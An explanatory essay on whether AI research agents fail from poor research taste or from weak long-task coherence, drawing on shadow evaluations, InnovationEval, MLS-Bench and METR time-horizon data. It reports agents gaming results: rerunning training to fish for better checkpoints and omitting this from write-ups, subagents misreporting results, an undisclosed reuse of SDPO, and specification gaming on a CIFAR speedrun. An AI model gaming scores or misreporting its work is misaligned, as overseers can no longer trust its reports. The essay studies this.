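# Long-horizon coherence as a confound in judging AI research taste

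## What research taste and long-task ability are, and why they are hard to tell apart

Research taste is the ability to choose problems worth solving and experiments worth running, and to draw the right conclusions from the results. Long-horizon coherence is the ability to keep goals, facts and plans straight over a task that takes many hours or steps, and to notice and repair errors. Human scientists need both, and so do AI agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser and GPUs (the processors on which AI models train and run).

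When researchers give agents open-ended AI research projects, the agents often do the engineering well but pursue poor directions. They may lack taste, or they may do worse at any task that lasts many hours, whether or not it calls for taste. Project length is therefore a confound, because it could produce the same behavior as a lack of taste.

### What a research agent does over several days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two such projects. They took the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model no longer resemble its training data, for a class of models that work on tables. For each question, an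 agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits, a Linux machine and access to the open web. The papers' original authors then graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

Like human researchers, the agents read the literature, formed hypotheses, ran experiments, sent drafts out for review, revised them and typeset a paper. In the project on tables, the agent tried and discarded six approaches within the first fourteen hours. It then settled on a paper with a negative result, arguing that no such detector could exist. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault. The paper then went through ten rounds of review and revision, and AI reviewers returned a "weak reject" each time. Late in the run, a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the finding,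 until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. The human expert gave the finished paper the lowest of six possible scores, and the persona paper got the second lowest.

An agent of this kind combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. The scaffold often also lets the model start subagents, which are further model instances with narrower jobs. In these runs, the agent could delegate work, keep a research log, and check how much money and time it had left. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form.

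The scaffold also has to work around the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. A run of several days produces far more text than that, so the scaffold usually relies on compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. If the summary omits something, the agent can no longer see it unless it saved that information to a file and reopens the file.

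### Research taste and execution

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running experiments, and analysing the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental judgment, divides much the same work by the ability it requires, into implementation and research taste. Implementation, also called execution, covers the coding, debugging and running of experiments needed to carry out a direction that someone has already chosen. Research taste has three components.

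Choosing the problem comes first and probably matters most, since excellent work on a dull question is still dull. Designing experiments means finding tests that could settle the question with reasonable resources. Interpreting results means knowing how strong a conclusion a finding supports, and when a disappointing result should end a line of work. The expert who graded the paper on tables objected to how the agent interpreted its results. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no internal signal would work.

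Some researchers call the choice of problem strategic taste and the choice of how to attack it tactical taste. The best-known tests mostly cover tactical taste. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the research question. Jaffe and Sherburn also fix the problem in advance, and they list the choice of problem among the things their benchmark does not measure. Agents in such tests still make many direction choices (which hypothesis or approach to pursue), but most of these are tactical. Results from these tests, good or bad, therefore provide little evidence about whether agents can find a good question.

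The line between taste and execution is also unclear. Chan and colleagues count writing code and collecting datasets as part of designing an experiment, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn count coding as implementation. Assembling a dataset is a programming task, but deciding which data would convince a sceptic takes judgment, and an agent often does both in the same session. Kirgis and colleagues report that in the two projects above, both experts complained that the agents had relied on small hand-picked or synthetic examples. That complaint could count as a criticism of the agents' taste or of corner-cutting in their execution.

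### Long-horizon coherence

Coherence can fail because errors build up. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step will still make one somewhere if the task has enough steps, and an uncorrected mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Most of the models did a single step almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell as the steps went on.

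A run can also outgrow the model's context, so that some facts drop out and others survive only as a vague line in a summary. The two research projects accidentally tested how much this matters. A software bug forced the scaffold to restart the agent's session fourteen times in the project on tables and five times in the persona project, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues saw no matching difference in the quality of the papers. This is weak evidence because it comes from two runs on two different questions, but it counts a little against lost context as the whole explanation.

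Agents can also lose track of goals, instructions and budgets. One form of this is instruction drift, in which an agent follows explicit instructions less and less as a run goes on. The agents in these projects had a page limit, and both final papers exceeded it. Each had one paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool available, but only one used it. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

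### Two agents with the same score

A made-up example shows why the final result of a project cannot settle which ability is missing. Suppose that a project succeeds if the agent picks a good direction and then carries it out without a fatal error. Agent A picks a good direction 60% of the time and executes perfectly, so it succeeds in 60% of projects. Agent B has much better taste and picks well 90% of the time. But its projects take 40 steps, and on each step it has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the work. Its chance of getting through all 40 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 67%. Its overall chance of success is

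0.9 × 0.99^40 ≈ 0.60.

An evaluator who sees only how many projects succeed would rate the two agents as equals. They come apart as soon as something about the project changes:

| Situation | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original project, 40 steps | 60% | 60% |
| Shorter project, 20 steps | 60% | 74% |
| Longer project, 80 steps | 60% | 40% |
| Someone else supplies a good direction (40 steps) | 100% | 67% |
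| Someone else executes flawlessly | 60% | 90% |

The arithmetic for Agent B assumes that every step carries the same risk of error and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make the same simplification in their own calculation and note that real models depart from it. In the research projects, for example, subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

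Luck also affects real projects, which can turn out well or badly whether or not the choices behind them were sound. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outcome of a single run depends on the quality of the agent's judgment and execution, and on its environment.

One might hope to do better by reading the log of a run and looking for the moment it went wrong. This helps less than it should, because a lapse of coherence can look exactly like a lapse of taste. The persona agent planned to compare three methods over roughly 36 to 48 hours of exploration. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results, dropped the other two, and ended its exploration after five hours. That looks like poor judgment about how much evidence a decision needs. But the agent also had instructions to explore for a minimum period, and Kirgis and colleagues list the rules on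 exploration time among those that the agents acknowledged early on and then ignored. So the same five hours could be a bad decision or a forgotten instruction. (The rule had an escape clause, too: a subagent could end the exploration early by rating it sufficient.)

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate solution only when little was left. The agent may have lost track of its budget, or it may just as easily have had a poor sense of which experiments were worth the money, which is a matter of taste.

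The coauthors, who were closest to these runs, also disagreed about why the agents failed to recover from early setbacks. The root causes they proposed included a lack of creativity, short-sightedness, and "epistemic lock-in", roughly an inability to let go of a conclusion once reached.

### Why the diagnosis matters

The two imaginary agents need different help. Agent A would gain nothing from a better memory. It needs training in judgment, or a person to set its direction, and could then do the rest alone. Pan and colleagues used an early form of such training, in which a model learned to make better choices from a teacher model that had already seen how each choice turned out. For Agent B, the sensible remedies are shorter assignments, better notes and summaries, and regular checks for errors. A laboratory that mistook Agent B for Agent A would have a person set the agent's direction,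 which is the one thing Agent B already does well.

The diagnosis also changes forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and research taste as separate inputs. Its first stage ends when AI can replace the entire coding staff of a leading company. The model estimates that date largely by extending the trend in time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) recently updated this measure for the evaluation group METR. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in taste. Its length depends partly on how good the AI's taste already is when the first stage ends, and on how quickly it improves after that.

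If agents choose badly only because projects are long, the progress that completes the first stage should carry them through much of the second. If they lack taste itself, longer time horizons could produce agents that can handle long engineering projects but still need someone to tell them what to build. Time horizons are hard to interpret even for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who work on the time-horizon model, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

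Jaffe and Sherburn show how sensitive one forecast is to the estimate of taste. They replaced the growth in taste assumed in one forecaster's version of the model with the faster growth they had measured. The chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capabilities come faster than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the exercise a naive extrapolation, and it relies on the large assumption that the skills they could not measure, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the ones they could.

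The newest forecasts leave less time to settle the question. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in its parameters. Extrapolating the trend in staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their largest piece of evidence, however, was an estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing overall, which does not show how much of the speed comes from better choices and how much from agents that can work for longer without going astray.

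The evidence can be read in three ways. Agents may lack judgment in particular, so that they would choose badly even in a project short enough to consider all at once. They may instead be weak at long tasks in general, with poor choices of direction as one symptom among several. Or taste may itself be a long-range ability, as Pan and colleagues treat it, because the benefit of a good choice often appears only much later in the work.

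## The view that agents lack judgment in particular

On the view that agents lack judgment in particular, they would choose badly however long the project was, and a longer project would only give the weakness more chances to show. An agent would be as likely to go wrong on the first afternoon as on the sixth day, even with a perfect memory.

If agents lack judgment in particular, their bad choices should come early in a run, before small errors have built up. These choices should persist when the scaffold changes or when the agent gets more time or computing power. Agents should also struggle with small, tightly controlled tasks that require a new idea. An agent that gets a good direction from someone else should do well. The evidence from 2026 supports most of these predictions, but not the last.

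### Good engineering and poor choices in the same runs

The best evidence for the view comes from the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set for Claude Opus 4.8. They call their method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as a team of human authors without seeing their paper. Both reviewers were confident in the low marks they gave the agent's papers (2 out of 6 for the one on personas, 1 for the one on tables).

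The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU-hours, and fetched outside reviews through a browser and an email account. They often hit technical obstacles and got past all but one, a bug in the open-source scaffold, OpenClaw, which the human team had to patch. No agent in either project got stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, although nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a question about this before the runs had expected one to.

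The agents also started with sensible ideas. Both experts noticed that the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, gave it 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark.

The problems began when the agents tested their ideas. The persona agent used only 5 of the 42 hours it had set aside for exploration. The agent working on tables rejected the last of its six approaches with about 110 hours left before its original deadline, but it never tried a fundamentally different solution after that. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aim within the first ten hours of its project.

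The tests behind these decisions were often underpowered, or too small to detect a real effect. Each agent began with its boldest hypothesis, ran a quick test on a small or artificial dataset, and moved on to something safer when the result was disappointing. It repeated this until it reached its weakest idea. Africa wrote in a progress report that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

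One of the persona agent's null results shows the problem. The agent wanted to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave much more widely, but its models never misbehaved. Africa thought the small, homemade training sets were largely responsible, because the effect is hard to produce even under good conditions. A researcher who knew this would have suspected the data before doubting the hypothesis.

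The project on tables is less clear-cut. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, wrote from experience in the field that the internal signals the agent had tried do not work, so the agent was right to drop them. Its results were sound, but it mistakenly took them as proof that no signal could work, and then spent most of the project defending that conclusion.

Both agents settled on their course early, as the view predicts. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, so even a decision in the fifth hour may come after a great many steps.

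### What the agents did with criticism

The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. The subagent that refereed them never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it found much of what the human experts found later. It made Nguyen's main objection to the paper on tables, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". It also complained, as Africa later did, that the persona agent seemed to have picked its five personality traits by hand.

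The main agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, although each could have handed the question to a subagent with a clean context. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its approval in their final reports.

The subagent's reviews provide evidence on both sides. The subagent had one short document to read and no history with the project, so project length cannot explain its mistakes. It mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. A reviewer that cannot tell which flaws are fatal lacks judgment in the sense this view requires.

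Yet the same model named the flaws when it read the paper fresh, while the agent that had spent days on the project failed to act on them. We would expect that difference if working for a long time itself harms performance. Kirgis and colleagues caution that, because both papers deserved rejection, nobody can tell whether the subagent recognizes weak work or rejects everything.

The habit of drawing large conclusions from little evidence also appeared in a different kind of task. After some pilot runs, the team gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the scaffold. The model gave too much weight to a single example and made sweeping changes, none of which seemed to address the basic problems.

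### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Kirgis and colleagues attribute only some of the failures to poor judgment. They identify five kinds: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to setbacks, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift. They attribute the drift to "context rot" during compaction, in which instructions lose their influence on the agent. An agent that can forget a page limit this way might also forget why it found a hypothesis promising, or that it planned to return to it.

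The expert reviews give some support to this reading. Nguyen noticed that the paper on tables describes its alarm one way in the main text and a completely different way in an appendix. Africa found that the persona paper's terminology drifted through the paper. An author with the whole paper in mind would be unlikely to make either mistake, and neither has much to do with choosing a research direction.

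There are good replies, though. The run with fourteen forced restarts failed in the same ways as the run with five. The agents hadn't forgotten their budgets either, since the log records that they checked their balances often. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from human data but work at a very different speed. The same thing happens in PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models. According to its leaderboard, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

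The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol is a more direct test. The team used Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw was the problem. This time almost all the instructions were in a single file that the model read on every turn, so compaction could not degrade them. If the agent stopped with money and time left, another copy of Sol reviewed the paper, and the scaffold gave the agent the review and told it to continue.

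The agent still ran underpowered experiments and contributed nothing new, and its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. It improved on the earlier runs in one respect, by finding and using a real dataset with natural shifts, whereas the earlier agents had worked almost entirely with artificial ones. The file preserved the team's instructions but not the agent's own findings or its reasons for earlier decisions. The rerun is therefore good evidence against forgotten instructions as the main cause, but weaker evidence against other kinds of lost context.

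Some of the failure may come from the design of the test. The agents had to produce a paper, so an honest agent that had found nothing could do little except write up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues accept this, but reply that a human researcher might have stopped much sooner, with enough time and money left to try something else.

The evidence is also thin. It consists of five runs: two pilots without extended reasoning, the two main runs, and the rerun with Sol. The pilots failed in the same ways as the later runs, with worse writing and more superficial reading of the literature. Turning up the reasoning helped, and the team tentatively expects that still more reasoning within each step might help further. They doubt that more days or more money would. Neither of the main runs used up what it had, and the experts objected to the choice of experiments and data rather than to their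 number. (The original authors, for comparison, had spent months on their papers and far more GPU time.)

People outside the team have suggested that the scaffold is more to blame. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports one expert's opinion that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter one would solve some of the problems. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay about the experiment, similarly argued that keeping long-term goals, budgeting time, and deciding when to stop exploring look like properties of the whole system rather than of the model alone.

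If so, better software could repair some of what looks like bad judgment. The team had already tried one such fix, the minimum exploration period, which it added because the pilot agents had explored too little. The later agents cut their exploration short anyway, but the rule was weak because a subagent could waive it. A scaffold that enforced the rule would be a fairer test of the critics' idea.

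### The coauthors' disagreement

Before the coauthors saw any results, the team asked twelve of them what would be the main cause if an agent failed to write an acceptable paper. Seven chose creativity and judgment, two chose metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), one chose execution, and two chose something else.

The coauthors still disagreed after reading the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example that some saw a lack of creativity where others saw epistemic lock-in. Still others proposed functional fixedness, the inability to see a new use for something familiar, or saw plain failures of reasoning and logic.

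The choice among these labels matters because each implies a different effect of project length. An agent that lacks creativity has no better idea to try, so a shorter project or a better memory would not help it. Lock-in, however, could easily result from length. Once an agent has written in its notes that no detector can exist, later summaries may repeat the claim, and each new session may start from it. A clean restart would then help a great deal. The agents could have restarted by using subagents with clean contexts, but they rarely did, so the runs provide almost no evidence on whether this would have worked.

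The core team chose to describe the failures as a lack of creativity and judgment. They disclose that some of them have publicly argued that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon, and that this could have biased how they designed the evaluation and read the results. To let others check, they released the expert reviews, the survey answers, and the logs they could make public.

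### Asking agents to invent a training method

The shadow evaluations rely on expert opinion. InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, uses a measurement instead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes its first results. The agents had to develop a new post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch then compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers that the models had never seen.

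That method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In a common form of training, a model gets a single score for each attempt at a task, which does not show which part of the attempt went wrong. But many tasks also produce text that does, such as the error message from a crashed program. SDPO addresses this by turning that text into a much more detailed training signal, so that the model in effect teaches itself from its own mistakes.

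GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results, and try again until they succeeded or gave up.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying earlier methods, but its technique made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the gains within the task's rules. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

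The transcripts show some of what went wrong. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Both recognized that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work those mechanisms were based on.

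This does not look like forgetting, because an agent that recognizes why a rerun is misleading and runs it anyway still knows the relevant fact. It does not look quite like poor taste either, since the agents may have known that the result was worthless and reported it because their training had rewarded high scores. That would be reward hacking, a third possible cause that has little to do with either judgment or project length. Owen and Bye think reward hacking is likely, but say it is unclear how far the behavior reflects deliberate cheating, confusion, or incoherence. In the shadow evaluations, where the agents had no single score to raise, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Those agents gave up attractive claims in favor of negative results.

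In InnovationEval, agents also failed to match the original SDPO result when they already had a good direction. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. By the time Epoch finished its write-up, newer models had also come out whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its submission, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

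Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does having them. This counts against the view that agents lack only judgment, because an agent that was weak only at choosing a direction should have succeeded once it knew the right one.

Fable 5.1's run can be read as more favorable to the view. The agent had a good direction and dropped it when early results looked bad, much as the persona agent had given up its boldest claim. A researcher who knows that a published method works will usually suspect a bug in the code before doubting the method. If there was a bug, the failure began in execution, and poor judgment then kept the agent from fixing it. But this is one run with one method, and the agent may have looked for a bug and not found it.

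### Tuning and inventing in smaller tasks

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test with much shorter tasks. It has 140 tasks from twelve areas of machine learning. In each, the agent must improve a single component, such as an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training). The agent receives the relevant code, complete implementations of at least three strong human methods, and a limited number of tests. Running the whole benchmark takes about 705 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU, or roughly five hours per task.

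Lyu and colleagues tried to ensure that only a better method could raise the score. The agent can edit only the component under study. General training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, stay within fixed ranges, and a size cap stops the agent from simply building a bigger model. To guard against limits so tight that they ruled out good ideas, they accepted a task only if each human method, rebuilt under the same limits, reproduced its published performance.

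The scoring rewards methods that work in more than one place. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. Every task has at least three settings, for example different datasets or model sizes, and the task score is the geometric mean of the scores S₁ to S_K in its K settings:

S_task = (S₁ × S₂ × … × S_K)^(1/K).

Suppose an agent's method scores 0.8 in two settings and 0.1 in a third. Its ordinary average would be about 0.57, ahead of the best human method, but its geometric mean is 0.4, which puts it behind. An agent therefore gains little from a trick that works on two datasets and fails on the next.

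The agents were far from reliably matching the human methods, and they were noticeably better at tuning than at inventing. They could search through options and recombine familiar ingredients, but human experts who examined their work found that genuinely new mechanisms were rare and often weakly justified. Lyu and colleagues also studied the effect of giving agents more chances to search, more computing power, or more background information, and concluded that none of these removes the difficulty on its own. They locate the difficulty in forming hypotheses, designing experiments, using limited trials well, and turning feedback into evidence, skills that together are very close to a definition of research taste.

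This is some of the better evidence for the view because the tasks are small and self-contained. An agent working on one component, and given the best existing methods, has less to lose track of than an agent on a six-day project.

This evidence is not conclusive, because people also find inventing harder than tuning. To show that agents lack judgment in particular, a study would have to find that they trail people by more when inventing than when tuning. A comparison with the best published methods cannot show this, because those methods are the successes of a whole field, and an ordinary researcher with the same few tests might not beat them either. The models that took the full benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are also older than those in the shadow evaluations.

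### From working engineering to failed judgment

Much of the case that agents lack judgment in particular is an argument by elimination. The agents' engineering kept working for days, so they must be able to handle long projects, and the failure must therefore have been one of judgment.

Kirgis and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment a similar system, OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, built an iPhone app and published it on its own. They also note that agents are far better at reproducing published research than they were two years ago. They take this to suggest that some kinds of open-ended research are hard for agents in a way that engineering and tasks with easily checked results are not.

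But the app was a much smaller job, costing roughly $25 according to 4o4-ai.pages.dev's *open world evaluations for measuring frontier ai capabilities*, whereas each of the two main research runs used more than $1,000 of model time. The research was far longer and more open-ended, so we cannot tell from this contrast which difference mattered.

The engineering inside the research runs raises a similar problem. The hundreds of experiments over six days were mostly short jobs, and a mistake in one need not spoil the next, so errors had less chance to compound. The line of research, however, had to stay coherent for the whole project. An agent could be excellent at every short job and still be bad at maintaining that coherence, without any special weakness in taste.

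Engineering errors are also easier to notice. When a system directory is missing, the machine crashes, and the agent can read the error message and try again. An agent that drops a promising hypothesis after a weak test gets no such message. Days of successful debugging show that agents recover well when feedback is quick and clear, but not how well they stick to a plan, or correct a bad one, when feedback is slow and vague.

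With quick feedback, agents can sometimes find new methods too. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to break the speed record for training a model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Each model had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the human record of 1.98 seconds. Fable introduced a downsampling technique, which reduces the amount of data to process, and cut the time to 1.828 seconds. It also gamed the task, partly knowingly, and people had to regrade its solution. The improvement that survived the regrading was still real, and Fable needed some judgment to find it. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that agents simply lack taste, but it fits the view that their taste fails when they cannot quickly check their choices.

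Researchers also classify the same behavior differently. In tests of older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, *InnovatorBench* found that agents were impatient, managed resources poorly, and relied too much on stock patterns of reasoning. It treats all three as problems of long-horizon decision making. Kirgis and colleagues also saw impatience and poor use of resources, but their account focuses on judgment and creativity. Someone who read only the two summaries might think the agents had failed for different reasons.

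AI systems also fail to change course outside research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, in which AI systems struggled to learn from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite it to support their own findings: Claude Opus 4.8 and two other leading models failed to improve over 30 attempts, although they could keep notes on what they had learned.

They also see a link to a known weakness of language models, which often fail to question the premise of a request. Models still lost marks on trick questions after they had mastered far more technical tests. Trick questions are short, so project length cannot explain those errors. If the same weakness led the research agents to defend a bad starting point for days, they would have the kind of fault the view requires, a fault of judgment that does not depend on length. But the weakness would be a general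 difficulty with revising first impressions, and it would affect other abilities as well as research taste.

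## The view that agents are weak at long tasks in general

Agents fail more often on longer tasks of almost every kind, including tasks that need no original ideas. A research project is longer than nearly anything else people give them, so agents could do badly at research even if their judgment were sound. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes agents as mostly having the skills for each step but having more trouble putting a long series of steps together.

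On this view, an agent that has lost track of its earlier results will choose its next experiment badly, but it will also contradict itself between sections and forget its page limit, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. Better judgment would help it little, because it would still be working from a confused understanding of the project.

Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than research. Evaluators have timed people on more than two hundred tasks, mostly in software, and can use those times to measure how an agent's success changes as the tasks get longer.

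### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it hires skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate instead. Each agent then attempts every task, usually six times.

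METR fits a curve to the results, with human time along one axis and the agent's chance of success along the other. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a statistical study of METR's data, writes the curve as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve passes through 80%. It works out as h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and less than a quarter when the curve is flatter.

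A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often take it to be the length of time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer in the first hours of a job, and an employee who knew the code would need less time.

METR also requires a long task to be a single connected piece of work. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such tasks should be hard for an agent with a poor memory, so METR's results are directly relevant to the view that agents are weak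 at long tasks in general.

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. A METR researcher discusses what that figure means in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

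The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

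The title of a paper by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The problem had been growing all year. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that the suite behind the Opus 4.6 estimate had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for many of those were guesses. The estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using.

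The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating them as exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed, which is reassuring for forecasts, but the argument about research taste depends on why each model's success falls as tasks get longer.

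### A half-life for agents

It is odd that an agent can manage an 8-hour task and fail a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just one 8-hour task after another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

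S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the 50% horizon, which now acts as a half-life. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Ord's model fits the view that agents are weak at long tasks in general, because it takes no account of the kind of work. If it held for research, agents would be very unlikely to succeed at projects like those in the shadow evaluations, where the human authors had spent months on their papers. Suppose such a paper takes a person three months, or about 500 hours, and the agent has a half-life of 40 hours, roughly the working week that the newest models manage. The agent's chance of success is then 2^(−500/40), or about 1 in 5,800, so the length of the task would be enough to explain its failure, whatever its research taste.

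The model also makes a prediction that METR's own figures can check. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

T80 = T50 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T50,

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 15 minutes against 59, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough given the noise in the data. GPT-5 fits less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. With a true half-life, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. Nor is GPT-5 unusual. In Zhao's fits to METR's enlarged task suite, the ratio is a quarter or less for nine of the ten models with a 50% horizon above 100 minutes.

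A low ratio means that success starts to fall earlier than the half-life model predicts and then falls more slowly. The agent fails more of the fairly short tasks than the model predicts, and completes more of the long ones. The obvious reading is that the hazard rate, which is the risk of failing in the next moment given success so far, drops as a task goes on. Ord came to accept this reading in February 2026, writing, as Zhao quotes him, that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". That would be a problem for the view, since an agent's errors are not piling up if it becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

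But the same low ratio can appear when the risk stays constant throughout each task. Suppose that half the tasks in a suite are easy for the agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes. The agent will have an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, a ratio of 0.22. Its failures on short tasks come mostly from the hard half, and most of the long tasks it completes are easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proves that every METR curve with β of 1 or less could arise this way, and that even a risk that rises during each task could produce such a curve.

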